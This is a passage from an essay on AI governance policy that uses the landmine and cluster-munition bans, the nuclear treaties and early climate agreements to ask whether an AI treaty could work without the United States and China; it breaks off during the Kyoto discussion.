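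The Chinese figure is doubtful. The campaign got it from officials of other governments who had negotiated with China, and Chinese officials called it exaggerated. In 2014 China told the campaign that it had fewer than 5 million mines, but did not make clear whether it had counted each mine inside the containers that scatter them from the air. If China had only 5 million all along, the three powers still held about 60% of the world's stored mines, rather than three-quarters, and the signatories held 15 to 20%.

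Production may also have been less dispersed than the number of producers suggests. The US Army estimated that the world made at least 190 million antipersonnel mines between 1968 and 1993. The 1999 stockpile figures for China and Russia add up to about nine-tenths of that, which leaves implausibly few for some fifty other producers and for the wars in Cambodia, Angola and elsewhere. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. But if the high figure for China was close to right, most of its stock was a single Chinese model, the Type 72, and China must have made a large share of the world's mines.

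Premise 1 is therefore right about the number of producers but wrong about stockpiles. As stated, the premise cannot explain why the ban did any good, because the treaty covered only a small part of the world's mines when it began.

### Why the ban could help at low coverage

Landmines did their harm in the ground, mostly in poor countries that had fought long wars, while those stored in Chinese depots injured nobody. With few exceptions, chiefly the former Yugoslavia, the worst-affected countries had not made the mines themselves. Foreign suppliers had shipped them in or foreign armies had laid them. Stopping the supply of mines from factories to wars could therefore prevent a great deal of harm, even if the largest arsenals stayed as they were.

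Thirty-four countries had exported mines, and by 1999 all except Iraq had at least declared that they had stopped, 22 of them by signing the treaty. It is hard to credit the treaty itself with this change, because the United States stopped exporting in 1992, France and others soon followed, and military specialists dated the last large shipments to about 1995, two years before the treaty existed. The campaign for a ban probably contributed more. The treaty then turned a voluntary halt into a legal duty for about two-thirds of the former exporters.

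Mine-laying also slowed before the Mine Ban Treaty took effect in March 1999. In the mid-1990s the UN and the US government estimated that people were laying 2.5 million mines a year and removing only 80,000. UN officials later called the 2.5 million figure a rough estimate that reflected unusually heavy mine-laying in the former Yugoslavia. By 1998 the US State Department believed that people were removing more mines than they were laying.

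The treaty mostly added work inside its parties' own borders. It gives each party ten years to clear its mined land, with extensions possible, and four years to destroy its stocks. Heavily mined countries such as Cambodia, Mozambique, Angola, Bosnia and Croatia all signed. Clearing a field benefits the people who live around it, regardless of what other governments do. For example, Croatia finished clearing its known minefields in March 2026, and its farmers benefit from this even if China never joins the treaty.

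Treaty coverage looks very different when measured by where mines do harm. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the newest edition of the survey, mines and other leftover explosives caused casualties in at least 54 countries and areas in 2025, of which 39 (72%) are parties. Premise 1 would therefore be better stated as the claim that the earlier treaties achieved something because many of the places where the harm occurred, and many of the factories that had supplied weapons to them, were in states willing to join. For AI, the corresponding measure is where the harm arises and who can prevent it there, which depends only partly on where the chips are.

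### What the mine ban achieved

Ninety-four parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields. Some of this would have happened without the treaty, because armies discard old ammunition and several governments began before the treaty took effect. Switzerland, for instance, destroyed its 3.85 million mines between 1992 and 1997.

Later editions of the survey list 51 past and present producers, leaving out a few states that deny ever having made mines. The number of states that still made mines or kept the option open continued to fall, reaching 12 by 2025, when only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them. The count rose to 15 in 2026, and Poland is now among the active producers.

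The number of governments laying mines fell steeply and then rose again. Global Issues, which reproduces figures from an earlier survey, lists 15 states that probably laid mines in 1999 and only two, Myanmar and Russia, in 2008–09. Iran and North Korea have since joined them, as has Ukraine, a party to the treaty that is breaking it. Non-state armed groups also lay mines, often home-made ones, in countries from Colombia to Mali. A treaty among states does little to stop home-made mines, because anyone with explosives and simple parts can make them.

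The treaty's record looks worst on casualties. The campaign recorded roughly 25 casualties a day in 1999 and a low of nine a day in 2013. In 2025 it recorded 6,929 people killed or injured, or 19 a day. Common Dreams reports the campaign's total for 1999 to 2024 as 165,724, or about 6,400 a year, so 2025 was worse than an average year under the treaty.

These numbers are an imperfect test of the treaty's effect because they include victims of unexploded shells and bombs, which it does not regulate, and of mines that armies laid decades ago. Early records were less complete, so casualties probably fell more after 1999, and rose less later, than the numbers show. Casualties also rise and fall with wars. Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), both outside the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. Syria's number rose by more than half because people were returning to mined land after the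 Assad government fell (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

Clearance greatly reduced mine casualties in Afghanistan, but it is hard to credit the treaty with the decline. Mines killed or injured an estimated 20 to 24 people a day there in 1993 and five to ten a day in 1999, according to Human Rights Watch. Afghanistan had not yet joined the treaty in those years, but foreign-funded deminers cleared hundreds of square kilometres. It has since joined, and it had almost 500 casualties in all of 2025, the most of any party.

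Clearance still depends heavily on foreign money. Much of it has come from the United States, so the treaty's parties have relied on help from a country that has not signed it. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that five donors provided 62% of the funding in 2025, and that an American freeze on foreign aid disrupted programmes around the world.

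### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small explosives called submunitions, many of which fail to go off and lie on the ground like mines. The 2008 convention banning cluster munitions has 112 parties.

Cluster munitions are distributed among countries much as mines are. UN News (2025) counted 18 countries that had stopped making cluster munitions, all parties to the treaty except Argentina, and 17 that still made them or reserved the right to, so about half of all producers had joined. The number still making them or reserving the right to rose to 18 in 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports evidence of recent production in nine countries, including Russia, China, India, Israel and two European Union members, Poland and Romania.

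According to DanChurchAid's *Cluster munitions continue to harm civilians as global progress faces new challenges* (2026), the 42 treaty parties that had stockpiles have destroyed all of them, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. In 2004 the US Defense Department told Congress that the United States had about 5.5 million cluster munitions with some 730 million submunitions. Russia and China have not published the size of their stockpiles. Even if both had none, the parties would have held only about a fifth of the world's submunitions, and the true share must be lower. The cluster munitions treaty, too, therefore covered only a small share of stockpiles.

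No party to the convention has used cluster munitions since governments adopted it, while ten countries outside it did so in the first fifteen years. This record is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it appears, because states choose whether to join. Governments that expected to need cluster munitions mostly stayed out, and many of those that joined had never used them. One would expect such states to comply fully even if the treaty had changed nobody's mind. The destruction of stockpiles is better evidence of change, since 42 governments gave up weapons they had paid for.

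Clearance has gone fairly well. Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), a paper for the treaty's review conference, reports that 18 of 28 affected parties have declared their clearance duties complete. The campaigners' count for 2025 was 11, so the two counts must use different definitions. MAG (2026), a demining charity, reports that more contaminated land came back into use in 2025 than in any earlier year.

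Casualties, by contrast, rose from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025. Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 of these to attacks and 117 to leftover submunitions, with at least 927 in Ukraine. A small part of the rise may come from a change in counting, because the 2024 figure excluded soldiers, while about an eighth of the 2025 casualties were not civilians. Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) also includes in its 2024 data some 40 attacks in Ukraine with no recorded casualty count, so the true totals are higher in both years.

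New attacks by non-parties in one war therefore caused most of the recorded harm, and a treaty among other states could not directly prevent those attacks. However, a party can find and remove old submunitions, such as those in Laos or Lebanon, no matter which air force dropped them.

### How stigma is supposed to work

Campaigners claim that the treaties also changed how non-parties behave, through a stigma effect that depends on four steps. If the treaties had affected only their parties, this account could end with the later growth in the weapons' use in wars fought by non-parties.

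1. A large group of states bans the weapon completely. Use then looks like a violation and no longer like an ordinary military decision.
2. Journalists, charities, legislators and allied governments apply that standard to every state, including those that never accepted it. The yearly surveys help by reporting on parties and non-parties alike.
3. A non-party that uses the weapon pays a price, such as protests, awkward relations with allies or trouble in its own legislature.
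4. Its government compares that price with the weapon's military value. If the value is modest, it gives the weapon up, limits it or hides its use.

The third step could work in concrete ways in the case of mines. In 1999 the United States stored antipersonnel mines in at least seven countries that had signed the treaty, including Germany, Japan and Britain, and had to argue with its hosts about whether the mines could stay. Its allies also had to consider whether their soldiers could fight beside Americans who laid mines. But Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand passed laws or made declarations that protected their troops in such operations, which removed much of the pressure they might have put on Washington.

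A change in behaviour does not prove that stigma caused it, because governments also give up weapons they no longer find useful. The campaigners' examples vary in strength. Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) notes that Israel and Cambodia, both outside the cluster munition convention, protested against the alleged use of the weapon against them, but most governments would protest against an attack with any weapon. Israel also agreed in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, which suggests that it objected to being attacked rather than to the weapon itself.

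The political scientist Adam Bower makes a careful case for the stigma effect in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court. He argues that states can change international standards of conduct through a treaty that the great powers reject, and that those powers may adjust their conduct to the new standard while still refusing the legal obligation. The United States is the obvious test, because its policy is public and it had the money and the military reasons to keep its mines.

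### The United States and mines

For a long time, American conduct was close to what the Mine Ban Treaty required, though official policy was far less steady. The United States last made antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cut its stockpile from 11 million to 3 million. It is not known to have used any between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

| Year | Decision |
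|---|---|
| 1992 | Stops exports |
| 1998 | Promises to sign the treaty in 2006 if it can develop alternatives |
| 2004 | Drops the aim of joining and keeps mines that self-destruct |
| 2014 | Gives up production, and use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Restores both options |
| 2022 | Gives them up again, with the same exception for Korea |
| 2024 | Sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Reverses the limits on use |

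The early restraint fits Bower's argument, especially from 2004 to 2014 and from 2020 to 2022. American commanders were free to use some kinds of mine in those years, so a government that ignored the stigma would have had little reason to hold back, but there is no record that they used any.

The United States also had little reason to lay mines. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces were trying to move along roads that their enemies had mined, and minefields of their own would have obstructed them. The United States halted mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so at least part of its restraint had causes other than the ban. The campaign against mines could still have been one of them, since it began before the treaty.

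The war in Ukraine distinguishes between the two explanations because antipersonnel mines had real military value there. In November 2024 the Biden administration announced a shipment of these mines to help Ukraine stop Russian infantry assaults, and it announced another in December. Yet in June 2022 the same administration had renounced making or acquiring them. It also ended a 32-year moratorium on exports. In surveys going back to 1999, the campaign had never before conclusively documented a transfer of antipersonnel mines between states.

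American officials stressed that these mines would stop working after a set time, but they did not disclose how many they sent or of which types. The reassurance and secrecy suggest that the government felt some stigma, but the United States faced few consequences. At least 29 countries expressed concern, fewer than a fifth of the treaty's parties. Ukraine, which broke its own obligations by accepting the mines, publicly thanked the United States.

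The same thing had happened with cluster munitions a year earlier. The United States had barely used them since its invasion of Iraq in 2003. Between July 2023 and October 2024, it announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine, some of which passed through Germany, a party to the convention. Handicap International (2026) reports that the State Department notified Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions. It also sees signs that the United States intends to resume production.

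The current administration has gone further with mines. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), researchers found images indicating that American aircraft may have scattered mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The images indicate antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban. But the Gator system normally scatters antipersonnel mines along with them, which may be why the campaign now lists the United States as a possible user, though the evidence is still uncertain.

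Bower's book came out before these events. His argument holds up fairly well for the period he studied, but the later record suggests a limit that matters to anyone hoping to repeat the effect. The stigma discouraged the United States from using a weapon it didn't much need. When the need returned, two administrations of different parties accepted the stigma without great difficulty.

The treaty's effect on non-parties may still have been large while it lasted. The campaign now estimates that non-parties held about 160 million mines in 1999, well below its original estimate, and that they hold under 50 million today. Their stocks have therefore fallen by at least 110 million, twice the number that the parties have destroyed. If the treaty caused only half of that fall, it would have reduced non-parties' stocks by as much as it reduced its own members'.

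Nobody knows the real share. Some of the fall comes from states that joined the treaty after 1999, and some from the routine disposal of old ammunition. A separate agreement on conventional weapons, to which China, Russia and the United States belong, also restricted mines that detectors cannot find or that stay active indefinitely. It prompted China to destroy 1.7 million mines and Russia half a million by the end of the 1990s. The great powers therefore reduced their stocks partly because of rules they had accepted.

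### Investors and Textron

Parties can also put pressure on companies in states outside the treaties. A government that has banned a weapon can forbid its banks and pension funds to finance the manufacturers, wherever they are based. Belgium did so for cluster munitions in 2007. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 for making antipersonnel mines, and in 2005 it began to exclude American makers of cluster munitions. Exclusion limits who can buy a company's shares and gives its other shareholders a reason to question whether it should keep making the weapon.

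Campaigners cite the case of Textron most often. The company, better known for Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, was the last in the United States to make cluster munitions. The Norwegian fund excluded it at the end of 2008, and other European investors did the same. In August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making cluster munitions.

The company attributed its decision to stop production mainly to falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get the approvals it needed from the US government and Congress for foreign sales. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports that Saudi forces were using the weapon in populated parts of Yemen. Investors had by then avoided the company for more than seven years without stopping production. They may have made the decision easier, but the loss of sales looks like the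 immediate cause.

Stigma probably contributed to that loss, since the complaints about Yemen drew on the idea that nobody should use such weapons. It put pressure on Textron through American politics as well as European shareholders. Cluster munitions were also a small part of a large business, so the company could stop making them without losing much revenue. A company that made little else would have resisted much harder.

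Singapore Technologies Engineering announced in November 2015 that it no longer made antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions. Singapore's government has not promised the same, so the campaign still counted the country as a mine producer in 2025. Investors have no influence over some other manufacturers. India's main mine producer, for example, is state-owned and has no private shareholders.

A government can still buy cluster munitions abroad after a domestic company stops making them. Nine years after Textron left the business, the United States had found a supplier in Israel. The National (2026) reports that Israel took on the three-year contract even though it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapon.

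### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania, which had never made, stored or used cluster munitions, left the convention banning them on 6 March 2025. Its government had decided in 2024 that it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions" against the threat from Russia. Lithuania was the first country to leave any of the five treaties that ban an entire class of weapon on humanitarian grounds, and more than 47 states expressed concern or regret.

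The Mine Ban Treaty then lost five parties in two months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they had watched minefields slow both armies in Ukraine. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined around the same time, and the treaty now has 162 parties.

The number of parties does not reflect how much has changed. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, which would give it the world's second-largest stock, behind Russia's and five times the size of the United States'. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Together, these mines would equal nearly 30% of all those that parties have destroyed since the treaty began. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

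These states left lawfully, giving the six months' notice the treaty requires. Ukraine could not do the same because the treaty does not let a party leave during a war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, which the treaty does not allow either. Ukraine remains bound, but it makes and lays mines, some of them 3D-printed. One volunteer group crowdfunded components for 10,000 mines to be dropped from drones.

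Some states accept the treaty despite having hostile neighbours. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. But governments stay only as long as they think they can manage without the weapon, and a state with modest industry can rebuild its stockpile within a few years. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012, and its planned production would replace nearly all of them.

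## Nuclear weapons: an earlier concentration in two states

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have held most of the world's nuclear weapons since 1949, so nuclear weapons are a closer match for frontier AI than landmines are. Governments have tried to regulate nuclear weapons both with and without the participation of these two states, so the results can be compared.

### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

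The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945 and was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The effective number of states in those years was 1, lower than it is today on almost any measure of AI.

In 1946 the American government offered to put atomic energy under international control. The offer drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials and scientists had written that spring. The report proposed an international authority. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant, the authority's main safeguard would be strict control of the raw materials for bombs. The authority would also do advanced research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, the group thought that a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

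Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added penalties for violators and a rule that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up controls afterward. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

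On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The large majority made no difference, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

Better terms might not have secured Soviet agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. He and Molotov prepared their counter-proposals carefully, but partly to deny the Americans a political advantage. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and had understood that President Truman would not give up the American ones.

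The 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy failed even though the outcome depended mainly on two governments, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was behind and had good reason to refuse rules that might keep it there. China could see a limit on frontier AI training the same way.

### Warheads by state

*Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimated that states had built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945. The United States had built 53% of these, the Soviet Union and Russia 44%, and the other seven nuclear-armed states 3%.

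The newest figures come from the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world's military stockpiles held 9,745 warheads in January 2026. Russia had 4,400, the United States 3,700, China 620, France 290 and Britain 225, while India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had 510 combined. The table compares these numbers with estimates for earlier years.

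| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Top-two share | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 98% | 2% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 83% | 16% | 99% | 1.4 |
| 1985 | 35% | 64% | 98% | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 38% | 45% | 83% | 2.8 |

The figures for 1985, close to the Cold War peak, are the least certain. They add up to about 62,000 warheads, while Kristensen and Norris put the peak at more than 70,000. Most of the uncertainty is about Soviet warheads, however, and the United States and the Soviet Union together held about 98% of the world's warheads whichever total is used.

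AI compute, with an effective number of 1.7 to 1.9 by location, is about as concentrated as warheads have been for most of the nuclear age. Its distribution is most similar to that of warheads in 1965, when the United States led the Soviet Union by about five to one, as it now leads China in known AI clusters. Twenty years later the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal, so a large lead can disappear even when the top two countries' combined share hardly changes.

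### Treaties that included the main holders

The main holders drafted, or helped to draft, most of the important nuclear treaties.

| Treaty | Who drafted it | Share of the world's warheads held by its parties |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | over 99% in 1965 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union, with changes by other states | over 99% in 1970, 95% in 2026 |
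| American–Soviet and American–Russian limits, 1972–2026 | The two states themselves | 98% in 1985, 83% in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | States without nuclear weapons | 0% |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but permits them underground. None of its three drafters has broken that ban. The amount of radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air, which testing had almost doubled, soon began to fall. But the treaty did little to slow weapons development, because its drafters moved their tests underground. About 70% of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963.

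France and China refused to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty and exploded some sixty more bombs in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980. Both therefore came to follow the treaty's main rule without joining. The treaty did influence outsiders, but they were minor nuclear powers, and the leading ones were already keeping the rule. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have to influence the leading powers when only lesser ones had joined.

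The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into five recognised nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In 1963, before the treaty, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s; nine have it today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only state to have joined, announced its withdrawal and then tested a weapon. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991.

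The treaty is only partly responsible for this. Many countries could do without a bomb because an ally's arsenal protected them, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Other countries had never wanted nuclear weapons. Still, the treaty's inspections made a secret programme harder to run, and the treaty gave governments a legal basis for punishing countries that ran one.

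For a long time, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did nothing to shrink the largest arsenals, even though its parties held almost every warhead in the world. The global total rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to over 60,000 in 1985. The treaty set no ceiling for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so its wide coverage had little effect on the number of warheads. An AI treaty that both the United States and China joined could fail in the same way if it imposed no specific obligations on them.

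The two largest holders of nuclear weapons set ceilings through agreements with each other, beginning with SALT I in 1972. Their last such agreement, New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Kristensen and Norris noted that such agreements had generally not required either side to destroy warheads and had not covered short-range or stored weapons. New START's ceiling therefore applied to roughly 3,500 warheads by the time it expired, just over a third of the world's stockpile.

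Even so, the world's total inventory of warheads, including retired ones, fell by more than 80% from its peak, to 12,187 in January 2026. Essentially all of that fall came from American and Russian dismantling. The agreements helped by making each side's reductions visible to the other, but the end of the Cold War was probably the larger cause. In 1991 both governments also promised, without a treaty, to make deep cuts in short-range weapons.

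### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and halted the required data exchanges. Both governments said they were still keeping to the numerical limits.

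President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept, and wants a new treaty that includes China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), his under-secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

China has about 6% of the stockpiled warheads, but it is adding to its arsenal faster than any other country. It insists that the United States and Russia make large cuts before it accepts any limit. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised further talks on reducing nuclear risks. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they announced no limits.

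The American government thus gave up limits on the United States and Russia, which hold 83% of the world's warheads, partly because the limits did not cover China, which holds 6%. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has now. Washington was evidently concerned about the expected growth of China's arsenal as well as its present share.

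This is a reason for caution about the coverage figures for AI, by which a treaty would lose little without China. It would lose far more if China's absence led the United States to stay out as well.

### The treaty without them

In 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. According to the UN's *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, parties may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, let another state station them on their territory, or help anyone else do these things. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has 75 parties. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026.

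The parties have no warheads, so the treaty can reduce arsenals only by changing what non-parties do. The parties also had little to give up, since nearly all had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban on stationing another country's nuclear weapons could have had more effect, because the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain, but none of these countries has joined.

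Parties to the mine ban could make their own people safer by clearing their fields, but no party to the prohibition treaty can protect itself from a missile by complying with the treaty. A party can help its own victims of past nuclear tests, which is worthwhile but does not reduce the danger from existing arsenals. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests, has been one of the treaty's most active members, and the review conference agreed on a UN programme to match affected communities with offers of aid.

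Defenders of the treaty argue that it influences the nuclear powers indirectly, mainly through stigma. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, gave two examples at the review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims that week. Parke said both governments knew the issue was important to the conference.

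The timing is suggestive but not strong evidence, because veterans and Polynesian campaigners had pressed for these measures for decades. Both decisions also concern people harmed by past nuclear tests. A government can compensate them while it enlarges its arsenal, as France is doing. In March 2026, President Macron announced an increase in French warheads. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in March 2021, two months after the prohibition treaty took effect.

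The stigma has not spread among the nuclear powers' allies either. Several European governments, including Germany's, want arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American weapons that NATO members already host. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but a treaty that took effect in 2021 cannot explain restraint that began 75 years earlier.

Stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads in 2025. This is weaker evidence against the treaty than it looks, because about 90 of them are Russian and mostly reflect a new estimate by Kristensen and Korda. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40. The war in Ukraine and China's military build-up would probably have pushed governments towards larger arsenals under any treaty, and the increase might have been larger without this one. But there is no sign that any nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because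 of it.

The treaty's supporters also hope that investors will refuse to finance the companies that make nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in such companies. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund began excluding them at the end of 2005, long before the treaty existed, and neither the Netherlands nor Norway has joined it. Investors can therefore act without the treaty, although it may have strengthened the case for exclusion.

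Exclusion is also unlikely to harm these companies much, because their customer is a government that regards the weapons as essential. The new American long-range missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget. Kristensen and Korda attribute this to poor work by contractors and unrealistic estimates, but the government is still paying for the missile. A contractor for the American nuclear arsenal is much less likely to lose sales than Textron was.

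A third argument is that the treaty gives nuclear-armed states a legal text they can join later. A state can destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and destroy them under an agreed timetable, which the parties have capped at ten years. It is too early to dismiss this argument, since China and France took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty let them keep their weapons, while the prohibition treaty would require them to give up all of them.

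So far, the nuclear record supports the objection to an AI treaty without the United States and China. Nuclear weapons are about as concentrated as AI compute, and the treaty that does not include their main holders has had no measurable effect on those states' arsenals. But concentration may not be the only reason, since nuclear weapons are also worth far more to their owners than landmines are.

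### What states without the weapon achieved

Governments other than the American and Soviet ones helped shape the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland campaigned for such a treaty from 1958, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in Geneva in August 1967, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

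Those drafts contained no article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one, and the next pair of matching drafts, in January 1968, included it as Article VI. Sweden then helped strengthen the wording. Article VI commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Mexico also secured stronger language on access to civilian nuclear technology.

States without nuclear weapons had influence because the United States and the Soviet Union needed their signatures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could work only if the countries that might build nuclear weapons agreed not to. But the states without them obtained only a duty to negotiate disarmament, with no numerical targets or deadline. The nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament remains a constant source of conflict, and in May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final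 document for the third time in a row.

Middle powers would have similar influence over an AI agreement if the United States and China wanted something from them in return, such as a promise not to build their own frontier models. Neither seems to need that promise now, because hardly any other country is close to building such a model.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly bound states that did not have nuclear weapons. Counting warheads is a poor way to measure its coverage, because it mostly restrained the building of new arsenals, and almost all the countries that might have built one were under its rules. An AI treaty among states behind the frontier could aim for something similar. In about three years, many countries may be able to train a model as capable as today's best, so their governments could agree on safety rules before they have large companies that would lobby against them.

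In 1967, without waiting for the superpowers, Latin American states signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of the region. None of its members had a warhead. Yet by 1979 all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified a separate protocol in which they promised not to use nuclear weapons against the members. The main holders accepted a legal duty under a treaty that others had written, although the promise was easy to make because they didn't have to give up any weapons.

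An AI treaty of this kind would have less support than the nuclear ones did. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and used their alliances and nuclear technology exports to do so. By contrast, a country that agreed not to train an AI model close to the frontier could download a Chinese one the same day.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

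Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to make and radioactive. Inspectors can weigh the material and detect traces of it in dust, and seismometers pick up underground tests thousands of kilometres away. Outside researchers judge the size of a state's arsenal from estimates of how much material it has produced. Advanced chips are also scarce and countable, but counting them does not show which model they are training, and anyone who has a trained model's parameters can easily copy them. Even an AI treaty that included both the United States and China would therefore be harder to verify than a limit on missiles.

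Governments own their nuclear warheads, so they can carry out a treaty by giving orders to their own armed forces. Private companies own most frontier AI models, so a government that joined an AI treaty would have to pass a law, enforce it against some of the country's richest companies, and defend it in court.

Warheads also have no civilian customers. Civilian nuclear power is a large industry, but its usual fuel is uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could therefore allow reactors and forbid bombs, with inspectors checking that nuclear material was not diverted to weapons. Frontier AI has no such dividing line, since a company may sell the same model for office work and for finding weaknesses in software. Limits would reduce American and Chinese developers' sales as well as their countries' military advantage, which gives both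 governments another reason to refuse them. But those sales give foreign customers some influence over the developers, which states without nuclear weapons never had over the makers of warheads.

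## Climate: agreements with large emitters outside or unbound

Every country emits carbon dioxide, so climate treaties regulate a far more widespread activity than nuclear treaties. But the United States and China each emit so much that if either stays out of a treaty, or joins without having to cut emissions, the treaty leaves a large share of global emissions without limits.

### How emissions are distributed

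The table shows carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry. The figures for 1990 and 2005 are calculated from EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), which draws on a European Commission database. The figures for 2026 are projections from the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly estimate by an international group of scientists, reported in CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). Shares are rounded separately. The last effective number uses EDGAR's 2024 shares for the smaller emitters.

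| Year | United States | China | Top-two share | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 22% | 11% | 33% | 12 |
| 2005 | 20% | 21% | 40% | 11 |
| 2026 | 13% | 32% | 45% | 7.5 |

Emissions are becoming more concentrated, but they are still far less concentrated than AI compute, which has an effective number of countries below 2 when counted by location. If every country except the United States and China joined a climate treaty today, the treaty could cover about 55% of emissions. Those countries have between 10 and 18% of the world's AI compute.

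In 1990, the base year for the Kyoto Protocol, the United States emitted twice as much as China, and Russia emitted slightly more than China. China now emits about two and a half times as much as the United States. It accounted for 72% of the growth in world emissions between 2005 and 2024, so exempting China did far more harm to the climate than one would have predicted from the 1990 figures.

### Being a party and being bound to cut

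The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that China, India and other developing countries joined only because they did not have to cut their emissions.

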